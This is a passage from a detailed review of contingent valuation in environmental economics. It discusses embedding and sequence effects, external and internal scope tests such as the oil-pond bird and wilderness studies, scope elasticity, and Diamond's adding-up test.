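The total is the same in any order because at each step the household gives up its full willingness to pay, the most it would pay, which leaves it exactly as well off as before. Whatever the order, it ends with four clean lakes and its original level of well-being, so it must have given up the same amount of money. This also holds when the goods differ. Carson, Flores and Meade imagine people in Chicago who would pay $100 for cleaner air in the city and then $30 more for cleaner air at the Grand Canyon. Asked in the opposite order, they would pay $60 for the canyon and then $70 for the city, so the value of each good changes but the total is still $130.

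Under standard theory, therefore, the total cannot change with the order. A part cannot be worth more than its whole unless people dislike the remainder, and the two can be worth the same only if the remainder adds nothing. The theory sets no general limit on how steeply a value may fall along the sequence, short of reaching zero. Values need not always fall, since some goods, such as a lake and a road leading to it, can make each other more valuable.

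Randall and Hoehn (1993), in *Embedding Effects in Contingent Valuation*, treat the constant total as the prediction that separates the economic explanation from the psychological ones, and mention a 1991 test by Pei-Ing Wu that supported it. Kahneman and Knetsch's table cannot be used to check this prediction, because no group was offered the goods in another order or valued the remaining environmental services separately. Checking whether the values of parts and wholes are consistent requires an adding-up test, in which people say what the rest is worth to them once they have obtained and paid for one part.

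Embedding lowers willingness to pay, but it raises willingness to accept compensation for losses that come later in a sequence. In Randall and Hoehn's example, a household has two recreation sites and likes them equally. It needs no compensation for losing one while the other stays open, but it needs some if the other has already closed. If the household with four clean lakes lost them one at a time, it would want about $8 for the first and $30 for the last, ignoring the effect of the compensation on its income.

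### Randall and Hoehn's syllogism

Kahneman and Knetsch had gone from the sequence effect to the conclusion that contingent valuation does not measure economic value. Randall and Hoehn wrote the argument out as a syllogism:

1. A valid measuring device gives results that do not vary with irrelevant conditions.
2. The results of contingent valuation vary with embedding.
3. So contingent valuation is not a valid measuring device.

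The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. It also requires that either embedding is irrelevant to economic value or the variation comes from the survey rather than from the values themselves.

Randall and Hoehn accepted the first premise as a definition. They also granted that at least some embedding effects were real and that better surveys would not eliminate them, which left only the missing premise to consider. They had reported such an effect themselves in 1981, when they and George Tolley found that people valued cleaner air at the Grand Canyon less as the third improvement in a series than by itself.

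To find out whether embedding is irrelevant to economic value, Randall and Hoehn used other economists' equations estimating how households in the Dominican Republic changed their spending on ten groups of foods as prices changed. They calculated what an 80 percent cut in the price of rice would be worth to a household that spent 224 pesos in all. The cut was worth 23.3 pesos if it came first, 22.3 if cereals had already become cheaper, and 14.8 if it came tenth, after similar cuts for all the other foods. The fall from first place to tenth was 36 percent. It was 55 percent for a 95 percent cut, but only about 5 percent for a 20 percent cut, from 3.8 pesos to 3.6. Price rises showed the opposite pattern, as the theory predicts. The compensation a household would need for a doubling of the rice price was 14.0 pesos if the rise came first and 16.2 if it came tenth.

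These are calculations, and no household took part in such a sequence. The equations assume that consumers have consistent preferences, so they could not have revealed inconsistency in real shoppers. They do show that consistent shoppers would value even something as ordinary as cheap rice differently depending on what else had become cheap, which is enough to refute the claim that embedding is irrelevant. They do much less to explain the size of the effects in surveys. The value of cheap rice fell 36 percent after very large price cuts on nine other foods, whereas the value of rescue equipment fell 88 percent after two questions.

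Randall and Hoehn found it harder to dismiss the possibility that the survey produces the variation. If embedding occurs with rice, it cannot be purely an artefact of interviews, but they thought interviews were likely to make it worse. A respondent with a few minutes to answer won't rethink the whole household budget, and may only move money around within a small mental account for the environment or good causes. Such an account soon runs out, so respondents offer too little for goods late in the sequence.

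They used the food equations again to estimate how much this matters. When food takes 40 percent of the budget, a household that can rearrange all its spending would pay 5 percent more for a 20 percent cut in food prices than one that moves money only within its food account. When food takes 1 percent of the budget, the difference is 27 percent, or 229 percent if the price cut is 95 percent. Most households spend very little directly on the environment, so their answers would probably contain the larger kind of error.

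On this account even the first good in a sequence gets too low a value. Randall and Hoehn also constructed a version of Kahneman and Knetsch's view in which the first good gets too high a value, because a person with "tunnel vision" overlooks everything else the money could buy. They thought that comparisons between surveys and actual purchases favoured their own version, but admitted that the evidence was "less than conclusive". In both versions stated values fall faster than true ones. So although the syllogism fails, a milder criticism remains, which is that interviews may well steepen a decline that would exist anyway. A figure such as $14.12 doesn't show how much of the decline the interview caused.

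### How steep is too steep

The critics could accept everything about the lakes and still object that the effects are too large. People in these surveys offer a tiny fraction of their income, so paying for one good should hardly affect what they can afford for the next. Chicago's air also seems a poor substitute for the Grand Canyon's. Daniel McFadden, who analysed a survey about wilderness areas for Exxon, thought that either the value of each additional area falls extraordinarily fast or people's answers are inconsistent with standard preferences.

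Carson, Flores and Meade reply that this intuition comes from shopping, where people choose how much to buy. Governments decide how much clean air there is, and individuals cannot adjust their own amount. They illustrate the difference with an old study of consumer demand in Britain, which estimated that doubling the price of clothing would raise the demand for food by 8 percent, and doubling the price of food would raise the demand for clothing by 21 percent. These responses are weak. But if a large change in price only slightly alters how much people want, a small change in how much they have must greatly alter what they would pay. When Carson, Flores and Meade inverted the equations to describe people with fixed rations, 1 percent more food reduced what a household would pay for extra clothing by about 7 percent, and 1 percent more clothing reduced what it would pay for extra food by between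 2 and 3 percent.

They also point out that most of a household's income is already committed to rent, loans and the like, so a payment that is trivial next to a year's salary may take a noticeable part of what is left.

The food and clothing example shows that consistent people can produce large sequence effects, but it can't establish that the effects in any given survey come from consistent preferences. Inverting the equations magnifies any error in the original estimates, and nobody has comparable estimates for the air over Chicago and the Grand Canyon. The defence is therefore hard to test, and an economist who sees a value fall sharply along a sequence can always infer that the goods were close substitutes. Bishop, who is sympathetic to contingent valuation, concedes that a fall from $152 to $29 "may strain credibility".

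### Pizza, orange juice and vaccinations

If embedding came only from hypothetical questions about good causes, it should disappear when people spend their own money on things for themselves. Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) tested this with restaurant vouchers. According to The Independent, volunteers received either cash or cash and a voucher for a main course, a dessert or both at a local pizza restaurant, and then stated the prices at which they would buy or sell vouchers.

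The procedure gave people a reason to be honest about the most they would pay. Each person named a top price, a random draw set the actual price, and the person bought the good if the actual price was no higher than the one they had named. They could end up overpaying if they named more than the good was worth to them, or miss a worthwhile purchase if they named less.

The values of the parts consistently added up to more than the value of the whole meal. This is harder to explain away than the result for the lakes, because a dessert is hardly a substitute for a main course and the price of a pizza barely affects a person's wealth. Bateman and colleagues concluded that the bias appeared where the traditional explanations would not have predicted it, and suspected that conventional theory leaves out some basic feature of people's preferences.

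Bishop describes a similar experiment that Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen published in 2008. The smallest bundle was ten small containers of orange juice. The next added five pens and some correction tape, and the largest also had a disposable camera. People again paid real money under the same kind of procedure, and the values were again inconsistent across bundles. The inconsistency disappeared in a separate treatment where the bundles went to charities. One would expect the reverse if embedding came from the pleasure of supporting a good cause. Alan Shiell and Lisa Gold also found embedding in a hypothetical survey about vaccinations, even when the vaccinations benefited only the person paying.

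Two experiments with cheap goods are limited evidence, as Bishop says, but they create problems for both sides. Kahneman and Knetsch's supporters can no longer treat embedding as a peculiarity of surveys about the environment, and economists who had explained it by substitution and income now have cases where neither seems strong enough. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach*, a later review, lists large sequence effects among the findings that economists first took for violations of standard theory. It reports that many of these findings now look generally consistent with the theory, while others also appear in data on what people actually buy. Showing that people are equally inconsistent about pizza does little to help someone who wants to know what a forest is worth.

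### Who chooses the order

If a good's value depends on its place in a sequence, someone has to choose that place, and a company facing a damages claim would choose differently from the state suing it. Kahneman and Knetsch took this as proof that the values are arbitrary. Carson, Flores and Meade accept that whoever sets the order has power, like a committee chair who decides which motion is voted on first. They don't consider this a defect of surveys, because in economics the value of anything depends on what else is available.

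Randall and Hoehn argue that the purpose of the study usually settles the matter. A court assessing an oil spill is considering what the public lost in one past event, not a list of future programmes, so the survey should value that loss alone. Willingness to pay already tends to understate such a loss, and valuing it late in a sequence would lower the figure further. This seems right for a single spill, and it rules out Kemp and Maxwell's 29 cents as a measure of damages. Bishop goes further and wonders why anyone uses sequences in these surveys, given how hard it is to value even one good.

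Hoehn and Randall showed in 1989 that too many proposals will pass if each agency values its own proposal alone, as the next addition to what the government already does. Suppose that cleaning each of the four lakes costs a household $16, and that a different agency is responsible for each lake. Each agency finds that cleaning its lake is worth $30 to the household and reports a gain of $14. If all four projects go ahead, the household pays $64 for cleanups that are together worth $60 to it.

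## Whether people will pay more for more of the good

A household with consistent preferences, like the one in the lake example, will pay more to clean four lakes than to clean one. Critics of contingent valuation say survey respondents often won't. Researchers check this with a scope test, which compares the values people give to a larger and a smaller good. In an external test, a different group values each size, so one group might say what it would pay to save 2,000 birds and another what it would pay to save 20,000. In an internal test, the same people value both. Surveys nearly always pass internal tests, so most of the dispute is about external ones.

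### Why the external test is harder

The NOAA panel distrusted internal tests because seeing several sizes of a good encourages people to name a larger sum for the larger size. Kahneman had already argued in 1984 that economists overlooked insensitivity to scope because they relied on such tests. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, add that a second number helps people interpret the first. Most people don't know whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot, for example, but they can see that it is more than 2,000.

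Carson replies that people in internal tests don't simply name a larger sum for each larger amount of the good. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, respondents valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the first rise highly, the second even more, and the third only a little, although it would have taken still more water. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers and displaced some species while helping others. The respondents had clearly followed the description, but they had all three levels in front of them, so their answers don't show how closely they would have attended to one level by itself.

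The external test is also statistically harder. Suppose that n people value each size and that their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ√(2/n) if the groups consist of different people, and

σ√(2(1 − r)/n) if the same n people value both sizes,

where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. People who are rich or love birds will tend to offer a lot for either number of birds, so r is usually high, and comparing each person with themselves cancels out these differences. If r is 0.8, an internal test needs only a tenth as many people in all to be equally precise.

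A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference D between two separate groups, using the usual 5 percent threshold and testing only in the predicted direction, researchers need roughly

n = 12.4 × (σ/D)²

people in each group. Halving the difference they want to detect quadruples the number of people they need. Answers about money also vary enormously from person to person, which makes σ large.

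### Lakes, birds and wilderness

The best-known failure comes from Ontario. Kahneman told a US government workshop in 1984 that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more in taxes to prevent a fall in fish numbers in all the province's lakes than in just the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Kahneman and Knetsch repeated the finding in 1992, and textbooks presented it as fact. Neither publication included a statistical test. Carson estimated from the graph in the original account that people would pay about 50 percent more for all the lakes than for Muskoka's.

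A difference of 50 percent is fairly large, and Carson remarks that an experiment that could not detect it would be pointless. But it will not reassure someone who thinks the lakes of a whole province should be worth several times as much as those of one district. The graph is evidence against the claim that people ignored the number of lakes, but it does not show that they gave it enough weight.

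The bird study, which William Desvousges and colleagues carried out for Exxon, is a much clearer failure. Migrating birds were dying in the Rocky Mountain states because they mistook ponds of waste oil for water, and people could pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group of respondents read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000, and another 200,000. On average, the groups would pay $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three, although the third group was told the nets would save a hundred times as many birds as the first.

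The researchers recruited people in Atlanta shopping malls, who filled in the questionnaire themselves. The sample contained many young people, and almost none of the respondents' characteristics helped predict what they would pay, which Carson takes as a sign of problems with the whole study. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cared about the survival of the population rather than individual birds could reasonably have thought that none of these losses mattered much. If 200,000 birds are about 2 percent of the population, there are about 10 million birds, and about 98 percent or more of them survive the year in every version.

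The labels make the study a poor test of whether people care about the number of birds, but they can't fully explain the result. Anyone who thought all three losses were trivial had little reason to offer $80 for nets.

Peter Diamond and colleagues ran the wilderness study, also with Exxon's money. They asked separate groups what they would pay to protect one of three areas: Selway Bitterroot (1.3 million acres), Bob Marshall (1 million) or Washakie (0.7 million). They found no statistically significant difference among the three values (p = 0.42) and concluded that people were insensitive to size.

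### Testing the same data again

Diamond and colleagues had tested for any difference among the groups, without taking into account the order of the areas by size. Theory predicts that payment rises with area, and a test that uses this prediction has more power. Carson and the economist Nicholas Flores fitted a straight line relating payment to acreage. Payment rose by $59 for each additional million acres (p = 0.01). A line through zero, on which value is proportional to acreage, fitted about as well, at $42 per million acres. The reversal is impressive, but it relies on three areas that differ in more than size, so people may have paid more for Selway Bitterroot for some other reason.

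In a stronger comparison from the same study, one group of 286 people would pay an average of $28.54 to protect Selway Bitterroot when no other area was threatened, and another group of 297 would pay an average of $78.90 to protect all 57 areas in the region. Selway Bitterroot holds about a tenth of the total acreage, so people would pay 2.8 times as much to protect roughly ten times as much land. The difference between the two averages is far too large to be due to chance. Kahneman and colleagues cite a less favourable result from the wilderness survey that McFadden analysed with Gregory Leonard, in which people would pay only 28 percent more for all 57 areas than for one.

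Schkade and Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people in their think-aloud study and reported that the number of birds had no significant effect on how much respondents said they would pay. Carson found that two very large answers, $1,000 and $1,200, had distorted the averages.

| Birds saved | People | Median | Mean | Mean without the two largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 28 | $25 | $84 | $54 |
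| 20,000 | 29 | $30 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | 30 | $50 | $122 | $88 |

The medians rise with the number of birds, and so do the means once the two answers are removed. With all 87 people included, a line relating the logarithm of payment to the number of birds also slopes upward, implying that people would pay about twice as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000. The slope is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test, which tests for an increase but not a decrease. That is a fair choice when theory predicts an increase, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.075.

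This study had very little power. The standard deviation of the answers was about $174, so by the formula above, it needed about 235 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a $40 difference, a 50% increase on $80. Schkade and Payne had fewer than a seventh of that number, so their experiment would have missed such a difference about four times out of five.

Carson also reanalysed the original bird study, using the data left after its researchers had trimmed the extreme 10 percent of answers. The fitted line starts at $47 and rises by $8.48 for each percent of the population saved (p = 0.001). On that line, people would pay about $64 to save 2 percent of the birds, a third more than for a negligible share. Even after trimming, the averages did not rise at every step. Carson concedes that anyone willing to accept evidence from a quick shopping-mall survey should probably count this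 study as a failure.

There is good reason to trim, because a single answer of $1,200 can dominate the average of a group of 30. But an analyst who trims after seeing the data can choose how much to trim, and may exclude people who would truly pay a great deal, whose values the survey is supposed to measure. The ordered tests are more convincing because anyone could have specified them before the interviews began.

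### Thirty-one passes and a later count

Diamond and Jerry Hausman wrote in 1994 that the tests by Kahneman and by Exxon's researchers were the only quantitative ones they knew of. Carson searched the literature since 1984 and listed 31 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values to goods of different scope. The studies cover topics such as road deaths, waiting times in Britain's National Health Service, spotted owls and rubbish on distant beaches, and passive-use value was important in 19 of them. Most of the researchers had used separate groups to value several versions of a project without one version influencing answers about another, and had not set out to test for scope.

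The list refutes the claim that people never respond to quantity in an external test, but it can't show how often they do, because it includes only studies that passed. A study could pass with one significant difference at the 10 percent level. A study of Kentucky horse farms is included even though people valued preserving all the farms less than preserving 75 percent of them, apparently because they found total preservation implausible. The list also includes reanalyses of the wilderness study and of Schkade and Payne's study.

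Carson knew of only a handful of clear failures and attributed them to small samples, poor design, telephone and shopping-mall interviews, or large programmes that respondents thought less likely to work. The other Exxon-funded test by Desvousges and colleagues has this last problem, since it offered a lower chance of preventing the larger oil spill. In a pilot survey about toxic chemicals in fish, anglers valued a complete information programme no more than a partial one, but they valued it more after the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand. This supports poor design as an explanation, although a researcher who keeps revising a survey until it passes will sometimes succeed by luck.

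A later review, *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017), found many more failures. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites it as showing that 27 of 59 studies of passive-use values failed external tests, including 7 of 11 studies of forests. The review also gives a failure rate of 54 percent for a wider set of 111 studies, some of them about goods that people use as well. That rate divides mixed results between passes and failures and adjusts for studies that share data, so it can't be compared directly with 27 out of 59. The failure rate rose from 49 percent up to 2001 to 59 percent afterwards, contrary to what the reviewers had expected.

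After its own oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP paid for the book in which this review appeared. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, disputes some of the grading. For example, the reviewers count a 2006 study by Banzhaf and colleagues as a failure, though according to its abstract it passed an external test. They leave out internal tests, and most of the studies with mixed results passed under some conditions. Whitehead had worked for the State of Florida on its case against BP, so this dispute too has a litigant's expert on each side.

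Even if the reviewers' grades are right, their count does not support the view that people are always insensitive to scope. If they were, about one test in twenty would pass by chance at the 5 percent level, but nearly half of these studies passed. Some of the passes may be in the count because studies that run several tests have more chances to pass, or because journals prefer significant results, but this is unlikely to explain all of them. The count does refute Carson's impression that failures are rare.

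The two reviews do not settle whether unfamiliarity itself makes failing a scope test more likely. Burrows and colleagues think surveys are likely to be less accurate for passive-use goods, because people have never bought them. Carson saw no difference between goods people use and goods they don't, but a list of studies that passed is poor evidence for that.

### Two fish, an eagle and a falcon

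One of the passed scope tests that Carson thought most convincing came from Los Angeles, where deposits of the pesticide DDT on the sea floor were harming the reproduction of four species. The researchers used in-person interviews, many visual aids and large samples. One group valued a programme to speed the recovery of two fish, the white croaker and the kelp bass, and another valued a programme that would also help the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People would pay significantly more for all four species than for the two fish alone (p < 0.001).

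Kahneman and colleagues call the design flawed because most people care more about eagles and falcons than about white croakers, and might have paid just as much for the two birds alone. They suggest that people value a list of different things at roughly the value of its most important item. On that view, the fish added almost nothing to the value of the four-species programme, and respondents were not sensitive to how much they were getting.

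The survey did pass a scope test, because in economics a programme that helps two fish and two birds is larger than one that helps only the fish, and anyone who cares about the birds should pay more for it. But it could have passed even if respondents ignored the number of species. The researchers could have distinguished the two explanations by asking another group to value only the birds. If that group had offered as much as the people who valued all four species, the objection would have been right. The results of an informal follow-up, which used ratings of importance instead of money, mostly fitted the psychologists' view.

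The bird study, by contrast, changed only the number of birds, not the kind of good. People have more trouble with such a change than with the addition of an eagle. Carson's list contains both kinds of comparison, so a count of its entries is weak evidence of how people respond to numbers alone.

### Arctic oil spills

In a Norwegian survey, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent a small, medium, large or very large oil spill in the Arctic. People would pay 1,086 kroner to prevent the small spill and 1,869 to prevent the very large one, or 72 percent more. This was the only statistically significant difference among the six pairs, so the same survey would pass a scope test that compared the smallest and largest spills but fail one that compared any other two.

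Low power would produce this pattern, because neighbouring sizes should differ less in value than the extremes. Respondents who notice only very large differences would also produce it. The researchers list 13 explanations for insensitivity from earlier work, including small samples, and tested several on their own data. Scope sensitivity improved when they allowed for how likely people thought the programme was to succeed, excluded some respondents based on follow-up questions, took account of sample size, and assumed that each increase in the size of the harm matters less than the one before. These adjustments are sensible, but the researchers made them after the survey, so a new survey that specified them in advance would be better evidence.

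Lopes and Kipperberg knew of only three earlier external scope tests for oil spills. Two had failed, including the one with the unequal chances of success. The third, from a 2017 study of the BP spill, had passed.

### The Amazon in a headset

If people struggle with quantities because they can't picture the good, showing it to them more vividly should help. Chung recruited people, mostly students, through a laboratory in London and showed them nine minutes of Amazon rainforest, either as video on a tablet or through a virtual reality headset. For the headset group, the room was heated to 32°C and scented like rain on soil. Both presentations ended with a satellite view of two conservation programmes, one protecting 20 percent of the forest and the other 50 percent. Participants then said how much they would donate to each, in random order. Half knew that one of their two answers, chosen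 at random, would be binding.

| Presentation | 20% of the forest | 50% of the forest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | £6.27 | £10.49 | 67% |
| Virtual reality | £7.20 | £12.76 | 77% |

Both groups were clearly willing to pay more for the larger programme, and the difference between the presentations was not statistically significant. Chung concludes that video is good enough for most surveys and that such presentations can overcome insensitivity to scope.

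The paper calls the experiment a between-subjects design, meaning that it compares different people. It does this for the presentation and for real versus hypothetical payment, but each of the 246 participants valued both sizes of programme, giving 492 answers. The scope test is therefore internal. Using only each person's first answer would not solve this, because everyone had seen both programmes on the satellite view before naming any sum. Lopes and Kipperberg mention a 2004 study in which people responded to scope when they knew all the options in advance, but not always when the options appeared one at a time.

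Surveys nearly always pass internal tests, so this pass does not show that video would have helped any of the 27 studies that failed external tests. The experiment also does not show that video works better than written descriptions, because no group received only text. People who felt more strongly that they were in the forest distinguished more between the two programmes. The headset strengthened that feeling, but it did not make the group as a whole significantly more sensitive to scope.

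When donations were binding, participants offered only about a fifth as much as when the question was hypothetical. They still offered more for the larger programme than for the smaller one. Those who watched the video offered £3.56 and £2.27, and those in virtual reality offered £4.03 and £2.33. The hypothetical answers were far too high as forecasts of donations, but they ranked the programmes in the same order, and the amounts differed by roughly similar proportions.

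### How the choice of estimator changes the result

When a survey asks each person to vote at a single cost, whether it passes a scope test can depend on how the analyst turns the votes into a value. Whitehead and colleagues repeated 52 comparisons from 16 published studies. Each comparison was between separate groups, and theory predicts which group should pay more. Only nine were scope tests, and the others mostly concerned health risks, payment schedules, and differences between real and hypothetical payments.

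The results varied with the method used to analyze the same votes. With the Turnbull estimator, 60 percent of all the comparisons were significant at the 10 percent level. With a related method that joins the points with straight lines, 73 percent were significant. With the usual logit curve, cut off so that nobody has a negative value, only 37 percent were significant, and five of the nine scope tests failed.

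The Turnbull method passes more tests because it smooths irregular votes and estimates only a lower bound, which it can do quite precisely. Irregular votes, or many yeses at the top price, make the estimate from a logit curve much less certain. Whitehead and colleagues warn that relying only on the Turnbull method and the related method may be particularly misleading.

They also retested the 33 comparisons that had failed with the logit curve, using an easier test that analyses both groups together and assumes that a higher cost reduces support equally in each. Fifteen became significant, but in nine of those the data contradicted the assumption. The researchers do not take these results to show whether contingent valuation is valid, since the original studies could have used better models or more information about respondents. Still, whether a published comparison passes or fails depends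 partly on the statistical method.

The NOAA panel's combination of a vote and an external test needs a large sample, because a single vote provides little information about each person. The 120 data sets that Whitehead and colleagues collected had an average sample of 433 people, or about 70 at each price.

### Reading a failure and reading a pass

In a 1994 addendum to its report, quoted by Lopes and Kipperberg, the NOAA panel observed that "in small samples, no effects are statistically significant", while in large samples everything is. The panel wanted to know whether the values were "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the harm, which a p-value cannot show.

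A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which differences the data rule out. In Schkade and Payne's full data, people would pay $38 more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, but the 95 percent interval runs from −$65 to $141. The data are compatible with people ignoring the number of birds and with people paying more than two and a half times as much for the larger number. This failure to find a difference is therefore not evidence of insensitivity, as it would be if the interval contained only small differences.

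Even when a test fails with a precise estimate, people may still care about quantity, since they may not be valuing the quantities the researcher has in mind. Carson imagines a survey that offers one group a habitat to protect five endangered species and another group the same habitat to protect two of them. People in the second group may reason that the habitat will save all five anyway, and offer the same amount. Some people may not want more of the good. Lopes and Kipperberg mention a study by Thomas Heberlein and colleagues in which people disagreed about whether more wolves would be an improvement, so a larger number could raise some values and lower others. In the same study, people who knew and liked the wildlife of their own two counties valued its diversity more than diversity across a wider region. A failed test therefore shows that the survey's average does not track the quantity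 in the questionnaire, but researchers need follow-up questions to find out why.

Passing an external scope test shows that people responded to something about the larger good, even though they had no smaller one to compare it with. This rules out the idea that everyone gives a fixed sum to a good cause. But people may have been responding to an eagle rather than to the number of species, and a pass between the smallest and largest spills doesn't show how people respond to the sizes in between. A pass also doesn't show that the increase is as large as it should be.

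An internal pass shows that people prefer the larger good when they can compare the two. That may be quite useful to a government choosing between protecting 20 percent of a forest and 50 percent, especially if it asks people about both. But a court assessing one oil spill needs a figure from people who have heard about only that spill. An internal pass gives the court little reason to believe that these people would have named a different figure for a spill ten times as large.

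## How much higher the value of a larger good should be

The NOAA panel would have rejected a survey whose values did not rise enough with the size of the harm, but never said how much was enough. A scope test shows only whether chance could explain the difference between two values, not whether the difference is large enough. With enough respondents, a survey could pass even if people would pay $81 to prevent a large spill and $80 to prevent a small one.

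### Scope elasticity

Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed judging the size of the response by its scope elasticity, the percentage change in WTP divided by the percentage change in the quantity of the good. When the quantities are far apart, it is easiest to calculate with logarithms:

scope elasticity = ln(WTP₂/WTP₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

An elasticity of 0 means that people ignore quantity, and an elasticity of 1 means that they value twice the quantity twice as highly. The household that would pay 30√n dollars to clean n lakes has an elasticity of 0.5, since it would pay twice as much for four times as many lakes.

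In the bird study, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. The elasticity is ln(88/80)/ln(100), or about 0.02. At that rate, doubling the number of birds adds 1.4 percent to what people would pay.

Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey about the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water in which the answers were more responsive. As the risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the value of reducing it rose from $3.78 to $15.23. The elasticity is ln(15.23/3.78)/ln(2.43/0.004), or about 0.22, so doubling the risk adds about 16 percent to the value. The same formula gives the following elasticities for other surveys.

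| Good | Ratio of quantities | Ratio of WTP | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas, McFadden and Leonard | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| Drinking-water risk | 608 | 4.03 | 0.22 |
| Road injuries prevented in the UK | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| Wilderness acreage, Diamond | about 10 | 2.76 | 0.44 |
| Amazon forest, Chung's video group | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.56 |

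The two wilderness rows are not comparable, because one counts areas and the other counts acres. If Diamond's respondents were thinking of 57 areas instead of one, their elasticity was 0.25, not 0.44. The choice of unit can therefore nearly double the figure, and we cannot tell from the survey which unit people had in mind.

A low elasticity has odd implications if it reflects what people really want. In the bird study, the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 to a household, or $40 per thousand. The other 198,000 add $8, or 4 cents per thousand, so the value of saving one more bird falls to about a thousandth of what it was. Kahneman and colleagues do not believe that income or substitution can explain this. They remark that polluters would welcome the news that cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes satisfied the public's demand for clean lakes.

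The drinking-water result looks better but may be harder to defend. A person may care less about the hundredth clean lake than the first, but removing one chance in a thousand of dying is worth about as much whether the risk starts at two in a thousand or at one, so the elasticity should be close to 1 for small risks. Strict proportionality would put the larger reduction at about $2,300. Many households could not easily afford that, so some shortfall is reasonable, but a tight budget would not explain a value anywhere near as low as $15.

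### Thresholds without a theory

Burrows and colleagues calculated scope elasticities for the 21 studies in their review that allowed it. Nine were below 0.1, twelve were below 0.2, and only three were above 0.5. They suggested 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response. Whitehead replied that neither threshold has an objective basis and that any elasticity between zero and one is plausible.

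Whitehead is right about the thresholds, because economic theory sets no minimum for how much WTP must rise with scope. *How are Scope and Adding up Relevant for Benefits Transfer?* (Kling and Phaneuf, 2018) cites work by Amiran and Hagen showing that rational people need not respond to scope at all under some plausible relations between market goods and the environment. For example, a household might be willing to give up $40 a year for clean lakes, but no number of lakes could make up for losing more than that. Once a few lakes have brought its WTP close to $40, further lakes can add almost nothing.

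But a range from zero to one excludes very little. It includes the bird study and any other survey in which respondents value a larger good more, but less than proportionally more. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020), in *Reply to Whitehead*, object that using the elasticity only replaces the question of whether the response is large enough with the question of whether the elasticity is large enough.

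Kling and Phaneuf looked for a benchmark in actual behavior, using the trips that 2,489 Iowans made to 127 lakes in 2002 and measurements of chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae a lake contains. They reported an elasticity of 0.95 for the value of cleaner water from one model of these trips and 0.50 from another, although their published estimates and formulas give roughly 1 in both cases. A survey about lakes in Virginia gave 0.80, and they thought the similarity might be a sign that the survey's elasticity was plausible.

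The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 0.80 does not come from the respondents. The model for that survey makes WTP proportional to ln(1 + Δ), where Δ is the improvement in water quality. The elasticity is then

Δ / ((1 + Δ) × ln(1 + Δ)),

which equals 0.80 for the improvement in question (Δ = 0.6) however people voted. Their votes determine how many dollars the improvement is worth but cancel out of the elasticity. The models of lake visits likewise produce an elasticity close to 1 for any small improvement. Kling and Phaneuf present their figures only as a proof of concept, and they found a similar problem when they worked from earlier reviews. One review of studies of endangered species implies an elasticity of 0.30 with a straight-line model and 0.73 with a logarithmic one.

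Better models of behaviour could provide a benchmark for goods people use, but not for passive-use values, which leave no behaviour to observe. Kling and Phaneuf suggest taking benchmarks for these values from the best surveys, but admit that this could be circular.

### The adding-up test

Peter Diamond, who ran the wilderness study, proposed a test that does not require anyone to decide what elasticity is reasonable. It checks only that the values of the parts, taken one after another, add up to the value of the whole. For parts A and B and a household with income Y,

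WTP(A and B; Y) = WTP(A; Y) + WTP(B once A is in place; Y − WTP(A; Y)).

The last term is the household's value for B when it already has A and has paid for it.

The wording matters for the lake household, which would pay $42 for two clean lakes and $60 for four. If researchers ask one group of these households about two of the lakes and another group about the other two, each group will say $42, and the total of $84 will seem to contradict the $60. But a household that already has two clean lakes, and has paid $42 for them, would pay $18 for the other two, which brings the total to exactly $60.

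Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations”*, quotes Diamond's 1996 example. Earlier surveys had asked separate groups about a partial and a complete cleanup of the Upper Clark Fork River Basin in Montana. Diamond proposed telling a third group that the government had already committed to the partial cleanup, explaining how people would pay for it, and asking what they would pay to complete the cleanup. That value plus the value of the partial cleanup should be "almost exactly the same" as the value of the complete one.

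If the researchers mention the first part but not the payment for it, respondents will answer as if they were slightly richer, and the parts should add up to slightly more than the whole. The difference should be negligible when the payments are small compared with income. Kling and Phaneuf state the opposite inequality in their main text, but the derivation in their appendix supports the direction given here.

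Answers can pass the test at any elasticity. Anyone who defends the bird study by saying that people care little about additional birds must predict that people who know the first 2,000 birds are safe would pay only about $8 to save the other 198,000. If a new group offered $80 for them, declining value could not explain the study's results. Nobody can check this prediction from the original data, because all three groups valued their birds from the same starting point.

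### Four parts of a cleanup

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies that allowed them to judge the size of the response to scope, and thought it inadequate in all three. One of these, a survey by David Chapman and colleagues for the State of Oklahoma about pollution of the Illinois River system and Tenkiller Lake, had passed a scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the criticisms were invalid because the critics had misinterpreted the survey.

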